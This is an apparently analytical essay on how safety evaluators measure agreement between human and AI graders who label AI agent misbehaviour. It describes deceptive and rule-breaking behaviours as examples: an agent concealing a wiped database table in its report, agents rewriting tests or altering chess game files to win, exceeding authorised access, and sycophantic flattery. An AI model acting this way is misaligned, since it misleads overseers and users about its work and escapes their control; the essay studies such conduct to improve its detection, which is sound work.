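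Only the last two studies in the table are directly about safety. Wang, Gu and colleagues labelled errors made by AI judges, which matters to safety evaluators who use such judges, but the tasks were ones such as finding a flight or editing a profile. The defects in Calboreanu's study were in written instructions, and the ESConv messages weren't AI output. Neither safety study measures agreement on both exact labels and categories, so they can't show whether graders who disagree about the exact kind of harmful behaviour still agree on its category.

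## How do AI behaviour categories differ from diagnoses?

Counting two labels as a match because they share a category assumes that the category groups related things. Doctors can test this for diagnoses without relying on agreement between graders, by following the course of an illness, finding out whether relatives have it and seeing which treatments work. If paranoid and narcissistic personality disorder ran in the same families and responded to the same therapy, confusing them would seem like a small mistake. There is little evidence of this kind about AI behaviour, so evaluators can't yet say whether false statements have more in common with concealed actions than with any other kind of misbehaviour.

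### Does the tree reflect anything real?

The taxonomy for the 100 transcripts groups "false statement" with "concealed action" because both mislead someone. Another evaluator might group the labels by what the misbehaviour damages. False statements and exploiting the scorer both leave people with wrong information about the agent's work, while concealed actions and exceeding authorised scope both weaken people's control over what the agent does. This grouping is about as easy to defend as the first, but graders A and B earlier had a kappa of only 0.25 under it, compared with 0.84 under the first.

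The higher kappa doesn't show that the first tree is better. Graders may mix up the labels within its categories only because those behaviours look alike in a transcript. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), which proposes classifying AI misbehaviour the way medicine classifies disease, gives a historical example. In the 17th century, the physician Thomas Sydenham grouped fevers by their timing. Malaria, typhoid and infections of the heart lining can all cause intermittent fever, so his system put them in the same group, although they need different treatments. Two doctors could have agreed on "intermittent fever" every time without knowing how to treat the patient.

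A shared base model might be the AI equivalent of a family history. If false statements and concealed actions belong in the same category, models that often do one should often do the other, and models built from the same base might share both behaviours. Training a model to stop making false statements should also reduce concealment more than it reduces exploiting the scorer.

These tests need reliable labels. Graders A and B can hardly tell the two deception labels apart (kappa is 0.19), so their labels would be poorly suited for this purpose. If graders confuse two behaviours, the labels will seem correlated even when the behaviours are unrelated.

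Response to treatment can also mislead about the cause. In one M-CARE case, an agent received 76 ambiguous instructions in 30 days and never asked what any meant. Jeong blames the model's training for supposedly teaching it that asking questions looks incompetent. Yet adding an instruction to ask for clarification seemed to solve the problem for the next ten days, even though the same paper describes new instructions alone as "palliative at best" for a condition that comes from training. The instruction may have hidden the trained habit, or training may not have been the cause. The figures also come from the agent's self-reports, so they are weak evidence either way.

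### Grouping by harm, mechanism or policy

Existing taxonomies use different principles. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) bases its categories on eight government regulations and 16 company policies. It groups 314 specific risks from these documents into 45 categories, which are grouped into 16 broader ones, and those into four. Three earlier benchmarks covered only 26%, 51% and 71% of the 45 categories.

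A category tree based on government and company rules has outside support, because anyone can look up which rules mention a risk. But those rules can change, and two risks that they group together may have different causes and need different fixes.

Zeng and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.86 between an AI judge and human graders on whether the model refused, complied or gave an unclear answer. Each test request targeted a known risk, so the figure doesn't show whether graders would agree on which of the 314 risks applies.

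In *Model Medicine*, Jeong (2026) wants to classify problems by mechanism instead, with a system like the ICD or DSM. The same harmful output can come from a badly written instruction or from the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers would rewrite the instruction in the first case and train the model further in the second. Jeong's M-CARE applies this idea to 20 cases in five categories. It calls the weights the "Core" and the instructions and surroundings the "Shell".

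Suppose a user tells a health chatbot that their chest pain must be heartburn. The chatbot suggests urgent care, the user objects, and the chatbot then says the user is probably right and doesn't need to see a doctor. The category of this transcript depends on how the evaluator groups behaviour.

| Grouping | Category |
|---|---|
| Conduct, as for the 100 transcripts | Deception, if the grader chooses "false statement" |
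| Harm | Physical health |
| Mechanism, as in M-CARE | RLHF Performance Artifacts, or Shell-Core Override Pathology |
| Policy source, as in AIR-Bench 2024 | Advice in Heavily Regulated Industries |

The mechanism row has two answers because the transcript doesn't show the cause. The chatbot may have learned to agree with users through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, or the company running it may have told it never to contradict a customer. A grader who can't see the company's instructions has to guess, and two graders who make the same guess will agree without knowing the cause.

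People also use names from different groupings for the same event. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it flatter users and endorse their mistakes. Jeong lists four names for what went wrong: a sycophancy problem, an alignment failure, reward hacking and over-optimisation. "Sycophancy" describes what the model did, while "reward hacking" is a theory about why, so two people could agree on every fact of the case and still choose different names.

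M-CARE's own categories show how hard it is to sort by mechanism. Shell Rigidity Syndrome, in which an agent follows its instructions too strictly, belongs to two of the five categories: problems caused by training and problems caused by instructions overriding training. Suppose one grader chooses this label, a second chooses a label found only in the training category, and a third chooses one found only in the override category. The first grader agrees on the category with both of the others, but the second and third don't agree with each other, which can't happen when agreement requires the exact same label.

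Another of M-CARE's categories collects stress tests, lessons about method and borderline cases. A match in that category means very little because its cases share no mechanism. The evidence for the other categories is thin too. Eight of the 20 cases come from one agent's reports about itself, including five of the seven in the training category, and no independent group has replicated any of them. Jeong calls the classification a working hypothesis.

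### Conduct and intent

"Deception" normally means trying to make someone believe something false. The database transcript shows that the agent's report left out a wiped table, but not whether the agent deliberately hid the wipe or lost track of it. An evaluator can ask the agent, much as a psychiatrist asks a patient, and M-CARE has a section for the model's own account. But the model might invent that account afterwards.

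Psychiatric words for AI behaviour raise the same difficulty, which *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) examines in detail. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about a traumatic event and fell after it read a relaxation exercise. GPT-4 might have been in something like an anxious state, or it might have continued the text the way human writing usually does, since its training data describes how people respond to trauma and relaxation.

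To test the second explanation, Schulz and Scheuber asked AI models from three other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. The models correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes. The experiment therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations, or rule out that GPT-4 had an anxious state. An agent that hides a mistake raises a similar doubt, because its training data presumably includes many stories of people hiding mistakes.

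For many safety purposes, the doubt doesn't matter, because the company that owns the database is misinformed either way. The simplest solution is to define labels by conduct, such as "left a destructive action out of its report". M-CARE does this well in a case where two models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, had to win at chess and altered the game's files instead of playing better moves, which anyone with the file history can check.

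Other M-CARE labels are harder to apply because they sound like claims about a mind. One is "Persistent Delusion Under Feedback", which describes a model that kept acting out a merchant role despite 540 signals that contradicted it. Jeong says that such terms apply "analogically, not literally". Graders who know only the name could agree about everything the model did but disagree about whether a model can have a delusion.

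Labels based on conduct group honest mistakes with lies. This is a drawback because better record-keeping by the agent might fix the mistakes but would do nothing about the lies. The evaluator can add a separate question about evidence of intent, such as written reasoning in which the agent mentions the wipe and then proposes leaving it out. Graders might agree about conduct far more often than about intent, and separate scores would show this.

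### One act with two names, or two acts

A case can get two labels because the agent did two things or because both labels fit the same act, and the measures for cases with several labels don't distinguish between these reasons. For example, an agent that rewrites a failing test and then says it fixed the bug has done two things, whereas the agent in the database transcript wrote one misleading report that "false statement" and "concealed action" both describe reasonably well.

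*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to collect ratings when more than one answer is reasonable. Graders pick either a single answer (forced choice) or every answer they find reasonable (response sets). In the paper's model, a grader's forced choice depends on which answers they find reasonable, whether they make a careless error, and how they choose between answers that seem equally good.

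Forced choice can therefore make different groups of graders produce the same agreement rate. Suppose half the graders think only "false statement" fits the database transcript, and the other half think only "concealed action" fits. Two graders chosen at random will agree half the time. If every grader instead thinks both labels fit and picks one by tossing a coin, two graders will still agree half the time, even though they all hold the same view. Response sets would separate the two groups, because everyone in the second would choose both labels.

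Some of the disagreement between graders A and B could be of this second kind. Both called the same 46 transcripts deceptive but chose different deception labels for 18 of them. If both labels were reasonable for 37 of the 46 transcripts and the graders picked between them at their usual rates, that alone would produce about 18 disagreements. The data can't show whether this happened, because each grader had to pick one label per transcript.

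Guerdan and colleagues also tested how much the choice of method matters, using five commercial AI models to judge whether online comments were toxic. The judge that looked best under the usual forced-choice methods performed as much as 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable answers. That was a yes/no task with no tree of labels, so the figure may not apply to a taxonomy. Response sets also have a weakness, because an overcautious grader can tick every label and partly match everyone.

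Graders may also label different parts of the transcript. Suppose the database agent had used an administrator account without permission. Grader A might label that step "exceeding authorised scope", while grader B labels the final report "concealed action". They would count as disagreeing about the category even if each accepted the other's label. They could also both choose "concealed action" and count as agreeing, even if one chose it because the report omits the wipe and the other because it omits the administrator account.

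Asking graders to mark the relevant passage would reveal both problems. The evaluator could then report how often graders marked the same passage and, where they did, how often they chose the same label or category.

### Severity within a category

An agent that doesn't mention renaming a temporary file gets the same label, "concealing an action", as one that doesn't mention switching off a security log. Two graders could therefore agree exactly on the label while one thinks the incident is trivial and the other wants to stop using the agent.

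A single category can cover both small and large changes in behaviour. M-CARE's category for instructions that override a model's usual behaviour includes a case where telling Mistral 7B to act as a merchant reduced the share of its remarks about governance from 16.8% to 15.7%. It also includes a case where competitive instructions cut Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of cooperation in a game from about 95% to about 20%.

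Partial credit based on the tree can make this worse. It gives half credit for confusing a trivial false statement with a serious concealment, because both are deception, but no credit for confusing two trivial problems from different categories. An evaluator who mainly wants to catch serious incidents should care more about the first disagreement than the second.

ICD-10 partly solves the problem by recording the severity of depression in the code itself, but clinicians often disagree about severity. A separate severity scale seems better for AI behaviour, because raters can then disagree about severity without lowering their agreement on the type of behaviour.

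The scale needs checking too. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* that a choice between "safe" and "unsafe" hides how serious a violation is, but that people use numerical scales differently. On a scale from 0 to 4, some use only the two ends and others mostly give a few scores. Two people can therefore rank cases in the same order but score them differently.

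Mishra and colleagues compared ordinary raters' scores with safe/unsafe decisions from experts who followed detailed rules. If a group of raters uses the scale meaningfully, the experts should judge items it scored 4 unsafe more often than items it scored 3, and so on down the scale. A safety evaluator could similarly check whether the transcripts a grader scored highest are the ones an incident team would investigate first.

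### When experts disagree on principle

Some disagreements would remain even if graders read the same passage carefully and understood the definitions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to practise and discuss the scales, the psychiatrists rated each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

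The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses. Across all eight qualities the correlation was 0.27, so most of the variation came from differences between the psychiatrists or from error. This figure isn't directly comparable with the kappas for labels, because the psychiatrists gave numerical ratings rather than categories.

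The lowest value, 0.09, was for whether the AI was clear about its limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this quality, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that a high score required the AI to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one accepted a response that didn't claim to be therapy and suggested getting professional help.

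Both positions are coherent, and neither psychiatrist was careless. If the evaluator merged the scores into "adequate" and "inadequate", the 4 and the 2 would probably still fall in different categories. Averaging them gives a 3, which doesn't represent either psychiatrist's view.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the conflict is irreducible, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. A rule that every response must say it comes from an AI would probably have made the scores for this quality much more consistent, and the study didn't test one. Someone would still have to decide whether to adopt such a rule, and that can't be determined from an agreement score. The study also included only three psychiatrists, too few to show how common each outlook is.

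Raters disagreed more on some of the most dangerous subjects. On average, ratings differed from the group's mean by 0.60 points for responses that risked encouraging suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for responses that risked punishing behaviour related to ADHD. The paper says that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but in its table, disagreement was very slightly higher for hallucinations than for suicide.

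An evaluator faced with this kind of disagreement has to decide what the grades are for. If they are meant to enforce a policy, the evaluator should write the disputed rule into the grading guide and say who chose it. If they are meant to show what experts think, the evaluator should publish the individual ratings, because a single label would hide the dispute.

### When AI graders share the same errors

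High agreement between AI graders can be misleading. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models from three developers to sort the conditions in written rules into those a fixed check can settle, such as whether a company kept its logs for 24 months, and those that need judgement, such as whether a disclosure is adequate.

When all four models answered that a fixed check was enough, the answer was correct in 32 of 33 cases (97.0%) for conditions from financial guidance and the EU's AI Act, but in only 34 of 41 (82.9%) for the rules of an AI agent that handles credit. These samples are small, so chance could explain some of the difference.

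The pattern of errors is more convincing. The agent's rules included 24 conditions that needed judgement. Claude Opus made the fewest errors of the four models, wrongly saying that a fixed check could settle seven of these conditions. The other three models made the same mistake on all seven. If each model had made mistakes independently at its own rate, all four would have been wrong together on only one or two of the 24.

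Under one rule, for example, the agent must not set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. The agent writes that field itself, so a grader who checked compliance by looking up the field, as its name suggests, would learn only what the agent claimed. AI graders could make a similar mistake with a transcript if they all accepted an agent's "backup verified" note.

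More detailed instructions can make models agree without making them very accurate. When Rhodes gave the models a decision procedure with worked examples, they became unanimous on 71 conditions from the financial guidance and the AI Act that they had previously disputed. They were right about 57.7% of these, compared with 49.3% for their earlier majority vote. Always answering "a fixed check is enough" would have been right for 74.6%. Berlin and Swanda's long definitions also made AI models agree more often, and Rhodes's result is a reason to check whether those models became more accurate too.

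The study is limited as evidence about safety grading because the models classified rules rather than behaviour, and all 73 conditions in the second set came from one agent. An AI model also supplied the reference labels for the financial guidance and the AI Act. Even so, the study shows that using models from several developers doesn't guarantee independent errors.

Another AI judge may share the same blind spot, so adding one isn't a reliable solution. Rhodes instead ran each proposed check and changed the records it read to see whether the check responded properly. This test rejected five of the seven shared errors, but it let through one new error and accepted only 20 conditions instead of 41. It was therefore right 85.0% of the time, hardly better than the unanimous models.

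For behaviour labels, the evaluator can plant known misbehaviour in some transcripts and see whether the AI graders find it. People should also check a random sample of the transcripts on which the graders agree, because reviewing only the disputed ones would miss errors that all the graders share.

### What evaluators can do that psychiatrists can't

Psychiatric categories are less secure than the comparison with medicine can make them look, because the tests that support them don't always agree. Schulz and Scheuber describe how high doses of amphetamine can cause a psychosis that looks very much like schizophrenia. The same drugs relieve both conditions, which suggests that the two belong together. But amphetamine psychosis usually ends within days of stopping amphetamine, which is a reason to keep them apart, as the diagnostic manuals do. The manuals also separate anxiety from depression,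 even though antidepressants help many people with anxiety disorders.

AI evaluators have an advantage here, because they can run identical copies of a model under different conditions. In M-CARE's best experiment, two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. They cooperated in about 95% of rounds without special instructions, but mostly betrayed each other when one was told to play aggressively and the other defensively. Neither instruction mentioned betrayal. Since nothing else changed, the instructions must have caused the difference, although ten matches in each condition are too few to measure its size precisely.

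Restarting an agent in a fresh conversation can help evaluators find the cause of a behaviour, somewhat as the course of an illness helps doctors diagnose it. If the agent stops hiding errors without its previous instructions and history, the cause was probably in that material. If it continues, the cause is more likely to be in the weights. Model Medicine proposes basing its categories on this distinction. Evaluators can often test it easily, but they need repeated runs because a model can respond differently to the same input.

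To find out why the agent hid the error, an evaluator needs a test for which the possible explanations predict different results. The agent in the database transcript might have forgotten an early step, or it might avoid reporting mistakes. The evaluator could rerun the task many times with a harmless early step instead of the wipe. If the agent usually reports the harmless step but leaves out the wipe, forgetfulness is a poor explanation. Even then, the agent may only be imitating how people write reports, so the test would not prove that it intended to mislead anyone.

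Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can test possible causes of its behaviour. For example, a model may make false statements because it has started to play a character it learned from its training data. If removing the internal feature linked to that character also stops the false statements, the character probably caused them. Outside evaluators usually can't run this test on a commercial model because they can't see or change its weights.

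These advantages haven't yet produced much evidence. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or tried to induce similar states in them. Most compared the machine with an identical copy that hadn't had the same experience, but none ruled out that the machine was continuing patterns from its training text. Only three tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none of the three was conclusive.

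## When is agreement on the category enough?

Category agreement is enough when every label in a category leads to the same decision, which may be true for one use of an evaluation and false for another. This test is more practical than asking whether the labels share a cause. Evaluators don't yet know whether false statements and concealed actions do, but they can decide what they would do after finding either one.

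### Three uses of the same labels

Suppose the labels determine which transcripts a human reviewer reads. If the reviewer reads everything in the Deception category, it makes no difference whether a grader chose "false statement" or "concealed action", so the category kappa of 0.84 is the right score. Graders A and B each flagged 50 of the 100 transcripts for deception, with 46 in common. The reviewer could make the remaining disagreement nearly harmless by reading all 54 transcripts that either grader flagged, instead of 50.

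Category agreement is the wrong score if the reviewer reads only concealed actions. Grader A flagged 20 of these and grader B flagged 22, but both flagged only 10 of the same transcripts. Raw agreement is still 78%, mostly because neither grader flagged the other 68 transcripts. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe a measure that leaves those 68 out. It divides the number of transcripts both graders flagged by the average of their two totals, which gives 48% for concealed actions and 92% for deception.

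If every kind of misbehaviour goes to the same reviewer, even the category doesn't matter. The evaluator then needs to know whether graders notice it at all, and these 100 transcripts can't show that because all of them contain misbehaviour.

Estimating how often each behaviour occurs is a different task from judging single items, because individual mistakes can cancel out. Guerdan and colleagues therefore test AI judges separately on each task. A judge that misses five deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags five honest ones makes ten errors but still reports the correct number of deceptive transcripts.

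Graders A and B have similar totals for every label, but using their labels to compare two agents can still understate the difference between them. Suppose 70% of one agent's deceptions are false statements, compared with 50% of another's. If graders make independent mistakes, equally often in both directions, a kappa of 0.19 between the deception labels means that each grader is right about 72% of the time. A grader would then report about 59% for the first agent and 50% for the second, so more than half of the real difference disappears. Detecting the remaining difference would take about five times as many transcripts as it would with perfect grading. With the category kappa of 0.84, the grader would report about 68% and 50%. When comparing agents, category agreement therefore supports claims about how much deception there is, but not about which kind.

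The third use is choosing a repair. Suppose the developer responds to both Deception labels by making the agent attach a full log of its actions to every report. Within Rule-breaking, however, exploiting the scorer calls for repairing the test, while exceeding authorised scope calls for restricting the agent's access. The evaluator should then give full credit for a near miss within Deception and none for one within Rule-breaking.

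This has the same effect as merging the two deception labels, so kappa is again 0.63, compared with 0.45 for exact agreement and 0.84 for category agreement. Of the 23 disagreements that still matter, 15 are between exploiting the scorer and exceeding authorised scope, so the developer should clarify that part of the grading guide first.

The decisions may treat labels from different categories the same way. For example, another developer might suspend an agent's access after either a concealed action or an exceeded scope. Merging those two labels lowers kappa to 0.39.

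### How costs become credit

If credit depends only on whether two labels lead to the same decision, a near miss gets either full credit or none. But some wrong decisions cause greater losses than others, and the evaluator can use those losses to set the partial credit in weighted kappa. The credit for confusing two labels is 1 minus the ratio of the loss from that confusion to the loss from the worst one.

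Suppose the developer estimates how many days of work each confusion would waste.

| Labels confused | Cost | Credit | Observed proportion | Proportion expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 and L2 | 0 days | 1 | 0.18 | 0.122 |
| L3 and L4 | 4 days | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| Labels from different categories | 10 days | 0 | 0.08 | 0.500 |

The graders' disagreements lead to an average loss of 0.15 × 4 + 0.08 × 10 = 1.4 days per transcript. Graders who guessed at the same rates would lose 0.125 × 4 + 0.50 × 10 = 5.5 days. Weighted kappa is 1 − 1.4/5.5 = 0.75, so the graders avoid about 75% of the loss from guessing. The unit cancels out, so the developer only has to estimate the relative sizes of the losses.

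Setting weights this way takes more work than using the standard linear or quadratic weights in statistical software, but those have a weak justification for this purpose. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* says that researchers introduced them "subjectively on an ad-hoc basis", although the resulting coefficients turned out to have simple interpretations. *Inter-rater reliability of the QuIS*, a study of ratings of how hospital staff treat patients, considered both schemes. Its researchers thought the seriousness of a disagreement depended on where it fell on the scale as well as how far apart the ratings were, so they devised nine schemes of their own and checked how much the choice affected the result. An evaluator who is unsure how serious each disagreement is could do the same with a few plausible sets of weights.

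The seriousness of a mistake can also depend on its direction. Restricting an agent's access when the test was at fault is a nuisance, while repairing the test when the agent exceeded its authority leaves the agent free to do it again. With a reference label, the evaluator can assign the two mistakes different penalties. Without one, nobody knows which grader was wrong, so averaging the two penalties is reasonable.

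### When users have different costs

Users of the same evaluation may need different measures of grader agreement. A company deciding whether to trust an agent's reports needs to know only whether the agent is deceptive, so the relevant agreement score is 0.84. For the developer choosing between three repairs, the score is 0.63. For a security team that only wants to find agents exceeding their scope, it is 0.49, the kappa for that label against all the others.

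The developer and the company could even disagree about whether the difference between two particular labels matters. In the database transcript, the developer might see no difference between "false statement" and "concealed action", since a full log would address both. The company whose records the agent wiped might have to tell its customers about the loss. If the label were "concealed action", the company would know to check the report for omissions, which it might not do if the label were "false statement".

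The evaluator can publish a separate score for each important use, along with the full table of label pairs for users with other needs. A single score based on the average of all users' error weights wouldn't apply to any of them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, likewise recommend publishing each AI judge's full table so that readers can recalculate weighted kappa with their own weights.

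### Could a developer just choose the lenient score?

A developer that wants its evaluation to look reliable has a reason to call many labels equivalent. It could claim that every kind of misbehaviour leads to "further training", which would put all four labels in one group and raise agreement to 100%. This is a serious objection to scoring by use, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer chose the decisions to suit the score.

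In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues (2026) asked three AI models how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that surgical studies should report each of 166 items. They then merged the five possible answers into three groups and compared the models' answers with those of a panel of surgeons. The table shows how weighted kappa changes across three ways of merging the same answers.

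| Answers merged as | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 3, 4–5 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 1–3, 4, 5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Claude leads under the first rule and Gemini under the other two, so publishing a single row could have made either model look better. İyigün and colleagues published all three and concluded that weighted kappa couldn't rank the models.

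The first safeguard is to set the taxonomy and the weights before grading starts, which also avoids the bias from choosing a grouping after seeing the results. The developer should write down its specific response to each label, such as "repair the test", and not just "further training". Outsiders could later check whether the developer responded to concealed actions and false statements in the same way.

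Weights fixed in advance can still be poor ones, however. *Inter- and Intra-Rater Reliability of a Standardized Infrared Thermographic Cellulite Severity Classification* used a five-grade scale, with preset weights that gave 0.94 credit when raters were one grade apart. But the data contained only the three lowest grades. When the researchers recalculated the weights for those three, the credit fell to 0.75 and the two reliability coefficients fell from 0.95 and 0.96 to 0.79 and 0.85. They reported both versions and advised readers to rely on the lower figures together with exact agreement, which seems right.

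Publishing the full table of label pairs is probably the best safeguard, because readers then don't have to trust the developer's choice of weights. For four labels, the table has only 16 numbers. It also shows whether one grader uses a label more readily than the other, which kappa can't. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that swapping an AI judge's counts of missed cases and false alarms leaves kappa unchanged, so an overly strict judge and an overly lenient one can get the same score.

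Most readers won't recalculate the figures, so the evaluator should also report category, exact-label and within-category agreement in the main text. For the 100 transcripts, a fair summary would be that the graders agreed on the category 92% of the time (kappa 0.84) and on the exact label 59% of the time (kappa 0.45). When both chose Deception, they chose the same label 61% of the time (kappa 0.19), and when both chose Rule-breaking, 67% of the time (kappa 0.35).

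The evaluator should also say how it combined results for different labels. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of one yes/no criterion that applies to 80% of cases and has a kappa of 0.9, and another that applies to 5% and has a kappa of 0.2. The average kappa is 0.55, but they say pooling all the decisions before calculating kappa would give about 0.85, and it could be about 0.89 if the judge and the human answer yes equally often. If the rare criterion is the dangerous one, the pooled figure hides a serious weakness.

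### Why there is no universal pass mark

A fixed pass mark would prevent some of this manipulation, but it would have to apply to very different tasks. Kappa depends on the mix of cases, the labels and the credit for near misses, so with a pass mark of 0.6, the 100 transcripts would pass for choosing repairs but fail for naming the exact behaviour. The psychiatrists who argued over thresholds for DSM-5 had the same difficulty. James reports that other researchers have criticised fixed thresholds as too rigid for complex or subjective tasks, and have proposed judging agreement against what repeating the same labelling exercise produces.

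How much agreement an evaluation needs also depends on how many graders decide each label. Kappa between two graders measures how reliable a single grader's labels are. If three graders voted and their errors were independent, the majority would choose the right category more than 99% of the time, compared with 96% for one grader. For the two deception labels, voting would raise accuracy from 72% to only 81%. The gains would be smaller for AI graders that make the same errors.

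The best argument for pass marks is that they stop people from deciding afterward that whatever result they got was good enough. An evaluator can keep that benefit by setting a target for a particular use before grading. For example, a second grader might have to confirm at least 90% of the first grader's deception flags. Grader B confirmed 46 of A's 50, or 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 97%. The target looks achievable, but 50 flags are too few to show that the graders have met it.

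### How much can 20 or 30 cases show?

People often check an AI judge against a small set of human labels. Suppose the judge and a person apply two equally common labels to 20 transcripts and agree on 16. Kappa is then 0.60, but one more agreement would raise it to 0.70 and one fewer would lower it to 0.50.

In this balanced case, Rao and Callison-Burch give the variance of kappa as about 0.64 divided by the number of cases. For 20 cases, the standard error is therefore √(0.64/20) = 0.18, and the 95% confidence interval is 0.60 ± 1.96 × 0.18.

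| Number of cases | 95% interval around a kappa of 0.60 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 to 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.44 to 0.76 |
| 246 | 0.50 to 0.70 |

With 20 or 30 cases, the confidence interval for kappa runs from "fair" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. That is precise enough to identify a very poor judge, but not to show that one judge is slightly better than another.

In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, five obstetricians classified the same 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate as normal or abnormal. Two of them agreed on 17, for a kappa of 0.69, and the same kind of large-sample formula gives an interval of about 0.38 to 1.00. The choice of graders adds uncertainty too, because the number of recordings each obstetrician called abnormal ranged from 6 to 12.

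These formulas are only approximate for such small samples. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer to resample the data many times and recalculate kappa each time. They also recommend keeping related cases together when resampling. If 30 transcripts come from only five scenarios, the evaluator should resample whole scenarios, because a grader who misunderstands one scenario may mislabel all six of its transcripts. Treating them as 30 independent cases would make the interval too narrow.

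An evaluator who wants to describe agreement with adjectives can choose them cautiously, using a method from a study of spinal scans. *Reliability of reporting differences in degenerative MRI findings of the lumbar spine* uses the highest band for which there is a more than 95% probability that the true value is in that band or a higher one, rather than the band that contains the estimate. By this rule, agreement on the 100 transcripts is "fair" for labels and "substantial" for categories, each one band lower than the estimate alone suggests.

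Some labels may not appear in a set of 20 or 30 cases. Kappa is undefined for such a label, and Rao and Callison-Burch recommend giving the label's counts and marking kappa as not available. Recording it as zero would make the graders look worse than the evidence supports, while leaving it out would hide that nobody has tested them on that label.

### "None of these" and "cannot tell"

The form should offer "none of these" for misbehaviour that doesn't fit any label, and "cannot tell" for when the grader thinks the transcript doesn't contain enough information. Both should be separate from "no misbehaviour", because each answer calls for a different response.

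A "none of these" answer indicates a problem with the taxonomy. Two graders who both choose it may have different behaviours in mind, so a match on this answer is weak evidence of agreement. Graders should add a short description, which the evaluator can use to compare their answers and to write new labels. Options such as "other deception" and "other rule-breaking" would also let graders earn credit for the category when they recognise it but find no suitable label.

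A "cannot tell" answer is harder to score. Rao and Callison-Burch work through 100 cases in which a person and an AI judge each choose between "met", "not met" and "cannot assess".

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Cases counted | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the case out | 70 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count it as "not met" | 100 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third answer | 100 | 60% | 0.37 |

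The kappas are similar here, but leaving cases out can inflate agreement much more if the graders skip the difficult ones. Suppose grader A had been allowed to answer "cannot tell" and had done so for 20 of the 41 transcripts where the graders disagreed and 5 of the 59 where they agreed. Leaving out those 25 transcripts would raise exact agreement from 59% to 72% without either grader labelling any better. An evaluator who leaves cases out should therefore report how many. Rao and Callison-Burch reviewed 24 papers on AI judges and found that almost none presented the treatment of such answers as a deliberate choice.

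Leaving a case out makes more sense when the grader never gave an answer. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, the published version of Moons and Vandervieren's paper, adjusts for ratings that researchers lost and for cases that a rater was never asked to classify. "Cannot tell" is neither, since the grader read the transcript and reached a conclusion. *An investigation into the avoidability of adverse drug reactions* shows how differently researchers can treat the same answer. It calculated agreement with and without "unassessable" verdicts, treating them as missing data, but it also counted a case as "extreme disagreement" if one rater called it unassessable and the other gave any definite answer.

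The evaluator can also decide how to grade "cannot tell" by asking what would happen next. If a reviewer reads every transcript that is flagged or unclear, "cannot tell" leads to the same decision as a flag and should match it. If the label is used to choose a repair, the response to "cannot tell" is to collect better logs. That isn't the right response to any of the four labels, so "cannot tell" should match only itself. If the goal is to estimate how often deception occurs, the evaluator can give a range. For example, if a grader finds deception in 45 transcripts out of 100 and can't tell in 10, the rate is between 45% and 55%, assuming the other labels are correct.

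Merging "cannot tell" with "no" during data collection makes all of this impossible. The toxicity ratings that Guerdan and colleagues used had combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers had to guess how many of the raters who chose the combined option would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best of the five judges and made the same decision as people on 61% of comments, compared with 6% for Mistral Small. If 40% would have, Mistral Small matched people on every comment and Sonnet on 42%.
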